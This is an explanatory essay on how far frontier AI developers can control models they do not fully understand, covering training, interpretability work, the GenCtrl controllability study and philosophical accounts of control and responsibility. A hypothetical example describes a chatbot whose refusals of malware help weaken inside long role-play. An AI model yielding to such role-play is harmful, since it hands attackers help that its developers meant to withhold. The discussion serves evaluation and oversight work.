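# Control without full understanding: what frontier AI developers can steer, debug and explain

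## How a frontier model is made, and which part its makers do not write

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build chatbots, programming assistants and software agents on top of them. The developers choose the data, the training procedure and the tests. Training produces the computation that turns a question into an answer; the developers do not write it, and nobody can trace most of a model's behaviour to its cause inside the model. Researchers, company heads and critics disagree about how far anyone controls such systems, and whether control requires understanding how they work.

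### A network of adjustable numbers

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Software first converts the text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (for instance, replacing negative results with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. One unit with two inputs might compute

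output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ come from the previous layer, while w₁, w₂ and b are parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the network does with its input. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. These change with every prompt, while the parameters stay the same once training is over. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next word or, more precisely, word fragment. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

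Large language models can have billions or trillions of parameters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to choose good values for them in advance, so they start with random values and let a procedure adjust them.

Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. The developer wants it to output 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives a slope of −16 for the error at w = 1, so increasing w slightly would lower the error. The training procedure, gradient descent, moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, w goes from 1 to 1.16 and the error falls to about 13.5. After many such steps, w settles near 3. The developer wrote the error formula, the step size and the rule for moving w,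 but the final value of w came from running the procedure.

A language model's error score is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in the training text. The score is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.20 gives a score of 1.61 and 0.21 gives 1.56. Each small adjustment changes billions of parameters at once, and training covers trillions of predictions. Quanta Magazine compares the researchers at this stage to a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. The comparison fits the individual parameters better than the whole training run, which engineers monitor and can stop.

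### From pretraining to release

Developers call this first stage pretraining. A pretrained model continues text, which does not always make it useful. Given a question, it may answer or add three more questions, since its training text contains both patterns. Post-training is further training towards the behaviour developers want, such as answering helpfully or declining certain requests. Some of this training has the model imitate example answers, and some uses a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less.

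In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of models, described the two stages as versions of the same method. The developer takes a flexible algorithm, gives it a lot of data and adjusts the network to be a little more like each data point, whether that is the next word on the internet or an answer that a human rater likes. He added that this approach has left machine learning researchers in the habit of judging outputs without thinking about how the network produces them.

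Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are tests that measure its behaviour on a chosen set of tasks or prompts. TIME reported in 2024 that for years the main way to find out what a new system could do, and what was dangerous about it, was to chat with it. Doing this in search of toxic or dangerous output is called red-teaming, and developers add safeguards in response. Developers also evaluate models during training, and they go back to post-training when a test turns out badly.

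A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the parameters on its own servers and sell access, so that it can continue to monitor and update the model. Or it can publish the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and retrain it. The choice affects who can control the model afterwards, regardless of how well anyone understands its internal workings.

### The written part and the learned part

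In a footnote to his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that developers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm, and that the model's actual mechanisms emerge from these ingredients. The architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the training algorithm and the formula for the error score are all ordinary code that an engineer can read line by line.

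The training data fall between what developers write and what they don't. Developers write the programs that collect, filter and mix the text, but no one has read all of its trillions of words. Similarly, developers can read the instructions given to human raters, but the scores also reflect the raters' own preferences.

Nobody writes a model's parameters. At one number per second, a person would need about 250 years to read the 8 billion parameters of a relatively small model. Even then, the reader would not know what the network does with a question about, say, decimals, because each parameter has its effect only in combination with a great many others.

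That example comes from 2024, when people noticed that language models gave the wrong answer when asked which is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. If a short program made the same mistake, a programmer would look for the comparison and might find that the cause is a line that splits each number at the decimal point and compares 9 with 11 as whole numbers. Replacing that line with a comparison of decimals would fix the mistake for every pair of numbers, and the programmer could explain why.

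The language model had no such line, because the code that multiplied and added was working correctly. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Transluce, an independent research lab, looked for the cause instead. Its researchers recorded which sentences and words most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a second AI model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the question about 9.9 and 9.11, the summaries linked some of the strongest activations to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 when read as a date or a verse number. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model gave the right answer.

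So researchers can sometimes find the cause of a learned fault inside a model. But Transluce found only an influence on one answer. Suppressing it is quite different from correcting a line of code, because a model without its date-related activations would presumably handle dates worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, applauded the demonstration but said the same repair in a five-line program would have been trivial.

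The website contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. According to the website, Deep Blue's engineers could have stated exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Large conventional programs are seldom this well understood. They contain unintended faults that can take weeks to find, but the search usually ends at something a person wrote in a language made for people to read. People don't write a language model's numbers this way, which is why, as the Deccan Herald reported in 2024, finding specific bugs in the code is a poor way to fix the model's problems. Engineers can still look for faults in the training code as they would in any other software.

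### "Nobody knows how these models work"

The sentence has been common for years, both inside and outside the field. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told Fortune in 2021 that it could be hard to reason about neural networks' errors because researchers did not understand how the networks work. In 2024, MIT Technology Review ran the headline *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*. The same year, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, called it "quite accurate" to say that we don't understand how neural networks work. In his essay, Amodei went further and called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

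Taken literally, the sentence is false. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that neural networks "aren't actually a black box", because researchers can see every parameter and activation, though they don't know what the numbers mean. Someone who has the parameters can repeat every multiplication that produced an answer. The software usually draws the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, but a developer can record the draws and repeat them.

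The replay does not provide an explanation. Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023) says a language model is all maths in the way a person is all atoms, which is true but often unhelpful. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears, and an answer in terms of quantum fields would be correct but useless. For language models, people have the equivalent of the physics but only scattered pieces of the gears. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have worked out procedures that models use to retrieve relevant words from earlier in a sentence or do simple arithmetic, but the full record of parameters and activations is of little use for predicting how a model will respond to a new prompt.

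"Nobody knows" is therefore too strong as a summary, though it is about right for most behaviour of most large models. Amodei has an interest in describing this gap, since his essay argues for more interpretability research (the attempt to explain behaviour from internal computation) and Anthropic hopes to gain commercially from that research. But Gao and Nanda, who work for competitors, describe much the same gap.

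In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed the opposite in an open letter to President Biden defending open-source AI. The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, whose logic is not transparent, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter's signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack. The firm later repeated the claim in written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models.

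Nanda answered that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, an article the journalist Garrison Lovely co-wrote during the 2024 dispute over a Californian AI bill, quotes DeepMind's interpretability lead calling the statement "massively against the scientific consensus". Committed opponents of the firm's position produced both this article and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the decisive evidence comes from the other side. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later conceded that it was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect".

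The letter would have been correct if it had claimed only that publishing a model's parameters lets outsiders inspect and test it in ways that a closed service does not allow. But its claim was about the logic behind a model's conclusions, which open parameters do not reveal by themselves. More than a year later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, still set out problems the field had to solve.

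### Turing's teacher

The idea of a machine that its builders cannot fully explain predates frontier models. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing's 1950 paper, describes an imitation game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by written questions. When considering which machines should be eligible, Turing wanted to allow one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was largely experimental. He was defining eligibility, not predicting that such machines would be built. He then restricted the game to digital computers, partly because a rule that allowed every technique might also have allowed a human being grown from a single cell.

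Turing's later remark is closer to present practice. He proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educating it, partly with reward and punishment signals that make the preceding behaviour more or less likely to recur. He saw that this might look paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do and so should not change. He replied that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. This division resembles the one between a model's code and its parameters.

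Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where programmers aim for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, though he admitted that they achieve it only with a struggle. He also warned that learned processes do not give completely certain results.

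Turing's teacher can predict a good deal but explain very little. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out the reverse possibility, that people could read what goes on inside an AI and might still be unable to arrange it as they like. Control concerns whether developers can bring a model to a chosen behaviour and keep it there, and under which conditions. Whether anyone can say which internal computations produce that behaviour is a separate question, about understanding, and needs its own evidence.

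## What it means to control a system

A household thermostat can bring a room to a chosen temperature and keep it there even if the person who sets it knows nothing about boilers. Like an autopilot or a chemical plant, it has a goal (20 degrees), a means of acting on the system (the heater) and a measurement (the thermometer reading). The measurement affects what the heater does next, and this is called feedback. Disturbances, such as a cold night or an open window, push the room away from the goal.

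Suppose each unit of heater power keeps the room one degree warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 degrees outside, 15 units keep the room at 20. A heater fixed at 15 units would work until the night turned colder. If the temperature outside fell to 0, the room would settle at 15. A thermostat set to 20 would detect the 5-degree shortfall and add 5 units, whether the cause was the weather or an open window.

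Feedback can therefore make up for ignorance about causes, but the size of the controller's corrections still has to suit how strongly the system responds. If the thermostat corrected by twice the difference each time, a room set to 20 degrees would jump from 15 to 25, fall back to 15 and keep repeating the cycle. If it corrected by more than twice the difference, the swings would grow. People often take the good regulator theorem of 1970 to show that a good controller needs a full model of what it controls. Whether it does is a question about understanding.

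A developer might want a chatbot to refuse to help with malicious software. The means of acting include example answers and reward signals in post-training, standing instructions placed ahead of the user's prompt, and separate programs that block some outputs. Evaluations provide the measurement, and the developer applies feedback by returning to post-training after a bad result. The disturbances come mostly from users, who write in unfamiliar ways or other languages, hold very long conversations, and sometimes try to get around the training.

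The measurement can also be in the wrong place. A thermostat with its sensor next to the radiator will keep that corner at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. Similarly, feedback from an evaluation pushes the score towards its target, but the behaviour changes as intended only to the extent that the score represents it.

### Control of what, and how much of it

People use the word "control" for several abilities, some much harder to achieve than others. The weakest is influence, where an action makes some difference to the system, perhaps an unpredictable one. Any user has influence over a language model, since changing a few words of the prompt often changes the answer. Reaching a chosen target in known conditions is harder, such as getting a model to refuse the prompts in a test set. Keeping the system on target under disturbance, such as prompts the developer did not prepare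 for, is harder still. A fourth kind of control is the ability to stop the system or reverse what it has done.

This ordering follows what an overseer would want before trusting a system with something important, but an overseer can have one strength of control without another. A passenger who can pull the emergency brake on a train can't set its speed. Stopping also differs from reversing, because a company can switch off a chatbot in minutes but can't take back the answers it has already given.

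A claim of control also has to specify what is controlled. It could be the training process, which developers set up and can stop or restart from a saved copy of the parameters, or it could be the model's behaviour on a given input. A training run can go to plan, with the error score falling as expected, and still produce a model with habits that nobody chose. Behaviour also depends on the instructions added by businesses that build on the model and on the prompts users write.

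Control also includes deciding whether to release a model, withdraw it or pause work on it. Companies used this kind of control in 2026 when they paused training and held back a release. Managers make these decisions, and they may be under pressure from investors, customers or a government. A company can have firm control over a model's release but only moderate control over its behaviour. If the company publishes the parameters, it can no longer withdraw the model, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

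### Reachable, controllable, calibrated

Control theory, the mathematics engineers use for autopilots and power grids, has exact terms for part of what it means to control a system. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, applied these terms to generative models. They treated each model as an opaque system, feeding in prompts and measuring the outputs without using any information about the model's parameters.

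In their set-up a conversation begins from a starting state x₀, which is some opening text. At each turn the user supplies an input u and the model produces the next text x. A fixed measurement turns that text into a value y, such as its number of characters or a score for how formal it is. The reachable set contains every value that some series of inputs can produce from a given start within a given number of turns:

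R(x₀, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ lead from x₀ to the value y at turn t }

A system is controllable on a set of values if every starting state can reach every value in the set. The controllable set is the overlap of all the reachable sets. Since a few unusual starting states could leave it empty, Cheng and colleagues allow a fraction α of starting states to fail. With α = 0.1, a value belongs to the controllable set if at least 90% of starting states can reach it. Their example has four openings as starting states (an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and requests for sentences of 1 to 10 words. If each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can be reached from exactly three openings, not necessarily the same three, those lengths form the controllable set for α = 0.25.

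Calibration is how closely the result follows the request. The researchers checked whether requesting a higher value produced a higher result and whether the relation was close to a straight line. They also measured the average gap between the requested and produced values.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the sets have to come from samples. Suppose the measurement runs from 0 to 1 and the researcher cuts it into N = 10 bins. She ignores any bin that turns up with a probability below p = 0.05 when she draws inputs at random, and she accepts an error δ of 0.05, meaning a 5% chance of missing a bin that she should have found. The number of samples m for one starting state must satisfy

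m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

If a bin has a probability of at least 0.05, the chance that a single sample misses it is at most 0.95, and the chance that m samples all miss it is at most 0.95ᵐ. With ten such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most 10 × 0.95ᵐ. This falls below 0.05 once m exceeds 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. The researchers tested the bound on Google's Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the true distribution, and repeated the estimate 200 times. The guarantee held with 104 samples, and about 40 would have been enough.

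For the controllable set, the researcher also has to decide how many starting states k to try:

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error from values wrongly included in the estimate, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. A value that fewer than 90% of starting states can reach has less than a 0.9ᵏ chance of remaining in the estimate after k starting states are checked. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, the formula gives 56.9, which rounds up to 57 starting states.

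All 57 reachable sets now have to be right. If each has a 5% chance of error, the formula guarantees only a 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%, chance that they all are. Raising that chance to 95% means lowering the allowed chance of error per state to 1 − 0.95^(1/57), or about 0.0009. By the first formula, this raises the samples per state from 104 to 182. The estimate then takes 57 × 182 = 10,374 conversations and has an overall confidence of 0.95 × 0.95, or roughly 90%.

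These guarantees are unusual because they hold for any model, however complicated, but the estimate can still leave out a value that most starting states can reach. When the values are separate categories, such as odd and even numbers, one that 95% of starting states can reach belongs in the controllable set for α = 0.1. Yet it has only about a 5% chance of appearing in all 57 reachable sets, as the estimate requires. A footnote in *GenCtrl* claims that the estimate never leaves out a value in the controllable set, which is true only when α is zero.

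Finding rare outputs also takes many samples. The paper's worked example tests whether prompting can bring a toxicity score into a chosen range, with 8 bins and p = 0.001, and puts the number of samples needed at 2,204. The formula actually gives 5,073; the discrepancy seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. A developer worried about an output that appears once in a thousand conversations would need samples on that scale, and the guarantee doesn't cover outputs rarer than p.

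### What happened when researchers asked for 25% formality

The main experiment concerned formality. Another language model wrote conversation openings unrelated to the task. The researchers then asked the model being tested for a story with a randomly chosen formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score was off by more than 0.1, the model received a fixed message with the requested and achieved scores and whether its text was too formal or too informal. This could go on for five turns.

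The models were SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, none was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five example stories at different levels, the controllable set covered the whole range by the fifth turn for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but not for SmolLM3-3B. The researchers had checked by hand that some prompt could produce the requested values, including the two extremes. The failure without examples therefore applies only to that way of asking, and a model can be called controllable only with a particular set of inputs.

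In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B picked the example nearest to the requested score and changed a word or two. Asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it first wrote text that scored 99.72%. After four accurate complaints that its text was too formal, it ended by repeating its second answer, "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which had scored 99.64%. That is within the tolerance, but the feedback had stopped helping. In other conversations the models overshot the target.

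Results on one task did not predict results on another. The table gives the share of the requested range that fell inside the estimated controllable set, with five examples and up to five turns.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formality, 0 to 1 | not full | full | full |
| Odd or even number | not full | full | not full |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
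| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Qwen3-4B was best at odd and even numbers and worst at word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences about quick brown foxes. SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy when asked for an odd or even number but still failed the test of controllability. Its failures depended on the opening, a pattern that can be missed in an average.

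The researchers also compared how well they could control formality in Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without giving examples. Larger models were more controllable, but how closely the output matched the request improved mostly among the smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, only somewhat better than the average difference of 1/3 between two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. Qwen3-4B, with five examples and five turns, had a median error of 0.09. On this task, at least, adding examples and turns helped more than using a larger model.

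The team asked image generators for pictures containing between 0 and 20 objects, across 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, was off by about 3.5 objects. When the team specified a corner, the models tended to put the object in the centre.

Saturation, the intensity of the colours in an image, is the clearest example of what controllability leaves out. Two of the models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of saturation in response to some request, so by the definition they could reach the whole range. (The main text of *GenCtrl* nevertheless calls saturation "not controllable".) But the level produced was almost unrelated to the level requested (correlation below 0.1). Someone who wanted 30% could repeat a request that had produced 30% before, perhaps one that asked for 80%. The same request might work from one starting state and fail from the next, because the definition requires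 only that each starting state has some input that works, and that input can differ between states.

"Some input reaches the target" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the model does what people ask". Control requires that such an input exist, but finding it is a separate problem, which the researchers deliberately set aside.

All of these models were small and far from the frontier, and they received short, harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee holds only for the inputs, measurement and openings used to produce it, so the results don't show how well a frontier model would follow the same requests. But they show that controllability can be tested instead of assumed, and that a model can pass one simple task and fail the next. The method becomes harder to use with many properties at once because the number of bins grows. The researchers suggest using fewer bins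 where possible, down to two for "safe" and "unsafe".

In the experiments, the user chooses the inputs, so a larger reachable set means more control for the user. But a developer who wants a model never to explain how to build a weapon wants that output to be unreachable for every user. The same measurement can serve both purposes, with opposite results counting as success.

### Control as repeatable success

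GenCtrl leaves out the link between what someone tries to do and what happens. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd puts this link at the centre of his account of control in *The Shape of Agency* (2021). He published a first version of the account in *The contours of control* (2013), where he observed that no general account of control existed.

Shepherd gives the example of Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run and his swing caused one, but he didn't control it, because he would rarely succeed if the ball came in a little faster or an inch higher. For Shepherd, an agent has control over reaching a goal to the degree that she succeeds across a well-selected set of circumstances, provided that her plan helps to cause what she does in each of them.

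The measure of control depends on what counts as success. In Shepherd's example, a darts player hits the bullseye 11 times out of 100, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on the precision required. Control also depends on the circumstances. An amateur may play well with his own darts in his own pub and much worse elsewhere, while a professional plays equally well almost anywhere. Shepherd refuses to average such figures into one basic level of control, because averaging hides what made the difference. He compares the full set of figures to a histogram with many dimensions.

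One could object that the result depends mostly on what counts as "well selected", since a person who makes the claim and also chooses the circumstances can pick ones that produce a high score. Shepherd requires a set of circumstances large enough that adding more cases barely changes the result, and a clear statement of what varies and what stays fixed. Beyond that, he lets the choice depend on what the investigator wants to know. This is reasonable for a philosopher, but when a company reports on its own product, a success rate is worth little without a description of the test.

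Shepherd presents his definition as a useful tool and doesn't claim it captures everything people mean by "control". He wrote it for agents with plans, and a company that trained a model months ago is an unusual agent. Still, the company's training plan helps cause the model's answers, and an evaluation measures how often those answers match the plan.

### Control and responsibility

A success rate doesn't determine who is responsible for the failures. Philosophers who study moral responsibility have a different idea of control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza named guidance control in a 1998 book. An agent has guidance control over an action if the action comes from the agent's own decision process and that process responds to reasons.

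A process responds to reasons if an agent using it would recognise strong reasons to act otherwise, and would act on them in a broad enough range of cases. Someone with severe agoraphobia may fully accept that he ought to go outside to help an injured person and still be unable to do it, so his process fails this condition. A process is the agent's own if she accepts that it has effects in the world and that others may fairly hold her to account for them. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, is still accountable for the result. Brainwashing can produce decisions that respond to reasons but aren't the victim's own.

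Someone can have guidance control over an outcome without being able to change it. Suppose a learner driver turns right because she wants to, but her instructor would have turned the wheel right if she hadn't. She guides the car even though it would have turned right either way. Similarly, a company that releases a dangerous model guides that release even if a competitor would have published something similar a month later.

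In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended this account from people to machines. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners and governments agreed that such weapons should remain under meaningful human control, but designers had no detailed theory of what that meant. Putting a person in the process isn't enough, since she may only press a button by reflex when a light goes on, or lack the information and options to do anything better.

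The two philosophers propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the relevant facts. They illustrate this condition with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did this perfectly, but it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

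The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognize that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which both kinds of understanding exist, but no one person has both. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

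Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, since the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly to blame. Control can also sometimes be improved without improving the machine. An autonomous car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful control on a road with separate cycle lanes. Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the notion remains relatively vague and contested in law, and that the philosophers' version leaves open whose reasons count.

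### One developer, several verdicts

In a hypothetical test by the company with the malicious-software policy, the chatbot refuses 98 out of 100 plain requests for such software, but only 60 out of 100 made within a long role-play. The company can shut the service down within an hour.

GenCtrl would sort the replies into "refuses" and "helps" and treat the users' prompts as the inputs. Users can reach both values, so the developer has failed to make help with malware unreachable. The result would be nearly the same if role-play worked only one time in ten, because reachability does not depend on how often a particular prompt succeeds, as long as the output is common enough to appear in the samples.

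For Shepherd, the frequency matters most. The company has a high degree of control over plain requests (0.98) and much less over role-play (0.60). An overall figure of 0.79 would not describe either accurately, and it would change with the mix of users.

Guidance control fits the release decision better than it fits the single answer. If managers weighed the role-play result and would have held the chatbot back had the result been worse, they had guidance control over the release, even though the chatbot still fails 40 times out of 100. If they had already fixed the launch date and no result could have changed it, they lacked guidance control, and would have lacked it even if the chatbot had refused every time. The account is less convincing when a company misses a danger it could not have recognised. The company's process may respond well to reasons in general, which is all that Fischer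 and Ravizza require, yet most people would probably excuse the failure.

Whether the chatbot meets the tracking condition depends on what triggers its refusals. If words such as "virus" and "attack" trigger them, the chatbot would refuse a teacher who asks how to protect a school's computers from a virus, and help a criminal who avoids those words. It could score 98% on a test set full of obvious requests and still fail the tracking condition, like the program that looked for snow. A broader test, with harmless requests that use suspicious words and harmful requests that use plain ones, would lower the success rate and expose the problem. Much of the disagreement between Shepherd's account and the tracking condition therefore disappears as the set of circumstances improves. They would still disagree about whose reasons the system ought to follow, which cannot be settled by measuring success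 rates.

Tracing could fail even if the chatbot refused reliably on every test. For example, the developer's testers might know about the role-play weakness but regard misuse as the responsibility of the businesses that buy access, while managers at those businesses accept responsibility but believe the refusals are reliable. This is the same problem as in the weapon case. Telling the managers what the testers know, or making the developer answerable, would fix it without changing the model.

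None of these verdicts required looking inside the model. One can check even the tracking condition by varying the inputs. Tracing requires somebody to understand the system's capabilities and likely effects, but that person may be able to learn these from tests and experience without knowing how the computation works. Some philosophers hold that control is never accidental because it involves knowledge, either of facts or of how to do something. Carter and Shepherd reviewed several such theories and concluded that none succeeds. In their view, control can exclude luck without requiring either kind of knowledge.

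## What it means to understand a system, and whether control requires it

Someone who claims to understand a language model may mean that they can predict its answers, that they know how training led to those answers, or that they can explain the computation that produces them. A developer can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The question of whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, which some language models got wrong in 2024, shows the difference.

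Behavioural understanding means knowing what a model will do in given circumstances. A tester could ask the model to compare several thousand pairs of numbers, wording the question in different ways. She might find that it usually gets 9.9 and 9.11 wrong, gets 9.90 and 9.11 right, and does better when the question is about prices. She could then predict most of the mistakes, and warn a bank about them, without looking at the model's parameters.

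Training-level understanding means knowing how the data, the training objective and the learning procedure shape behaviour. The training text contains prices and measurements, where 9.9 is larger, but also dates, Bible verses and software versions, where 9.11 comes later. Pretraining rewards correct predictions in all of these contexts, so a model asked without context which number is larger could plausibly answer either way. If this explanation is right, the model should also make mistakes comparing 3.9 and 3.11, and a model trained on text without dates, verses and version numbers should do better. Until someone trains that second model, the explanation is a reasonable guess.

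Mechanistic understanding is knowing which internal computations produce a behaviour, and how. Transluce gained part of this understanding when it corrected a model's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8 by suppressing activations related to dates and Bible verses. A full account would also cover how the model represents the digits, where it compares them and how the date-related activations affect the comparison.

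According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), neuroscientists usually want a simplified story about how a system transforms information, roughly what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. For example, one story is that successive visual areas of the brain "untangle" their input, so that an animal can recognise the same object despite changes in how it looks. This story leaves out most of the details of which neuron fires when, and would be useless if it included them. Similarly, an explanation of an artificial neural network would not list every multiplication.

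All three kinds of understanding are incomplete for current models. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as limited in reproducibility, predictability and explainability.

### Understanding the recipe

In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, who study both brains and artificial networks, argued that a network is much easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They suggested by analogy that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the finished brain.

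On this view, the compact description of a network is its architecture, objective and learning rule, and everything else follows from them. Developers of frontier models would then understand their models rather well, since they wrote all three.

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that process images, gives reasons to want more than the training recipe as an explanation. Only certain sets of weights let a network perform well, and those sets may share properties that would provide a shorter and more informative description. Researchers have begun to look for these properties, for instance by testing networks with random weights to see how much the architecture contributes by itself. The recipe is also incomplete without the training data, which are too large to include in a compact explanation. Image networks were often trained on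 ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and a language model's training text is far larger.

The training recipe is also hard to use for answering particular questions about a model. In principle, the code, the data and the random starting values determine the weights. But to find out how the model will compare 9.9 and 9.11, a developer has to run the training, and by then she can just ask the model. Two runs with different starting values might give different answers. The recipe is more helpful for explaining broad tendencies, such as why a model trained on a lot of software writes good code.

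### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the best-known definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything that bears on whether and why its result is right. A tax program can therefore be opaque to the taxpayer but clear to the programmer. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of being they are. Reading a small model's parameters one at a time would take a person 250 years, which suggests that language models are essentially opaque, at least to people who read them this way.

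Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity from the position of a decision-maker who knows the input and the desirable output but cannot survey the steps between them in time. A hospital manager with an hour to decide, for example, cannot use an explanation that takes a research team six months to produce.

Humphreys was writing mainly about computer simulations, and he worried that opacity reduces our understanding. With a traditional model, people can break the path from input to output into steps and judge each step separately. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, agrees that simulations contain too many computations for a person to follow but argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. Language models are evidence for his view, since replaying every multiplication behind an answer still doesn't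 explain the answer. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, goes further and argues that some opacity has nothing to do with the limits of the person studying the system.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that how much harm opacity does depends on the scientist's goal. A scientist who wants a mechanistic explanation needs to identify the parts of a mechanism and how they are causally organised. Large models make this difficult, and adding features improves a model's performance but also makes it larger. A scientist who only wants to classify things, such as galaxies by shape, does not need to relate the model's components to a mechanism, so opacity does not reduce her control over the task. This seems right, but she still needs some reason to believe that the classifications are correct, and whether a good track record is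 reason enough is a question about trust.

### A repair nobody can explain

Suppose a developer adds 2,000 decimal comparisons to the post-training data, and the model's error rate on new comparisons falls from 40% to 2%. She doesn't know which internal computations changed. Philosophers of science disagree about whether she has gained any understanding.

Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, would probably say that she does. His main example is a 1990 simulation in which the physicist Uzi Landman and his co-workers brought a nickel tip close to a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the researchers pulled it back, a nanometre-sized gold wire formed. Landman was amazed, although the simulation rested on well-known physical laws. Some years later, experimenters confirmed that real gold does this. In another simulation, Landman's team found that a lubricant squeezed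 into a very narrow gap formed ordered layers and increased friction. They then made the gap oscillate slightly, which disturbed the layers and lowered the friction.

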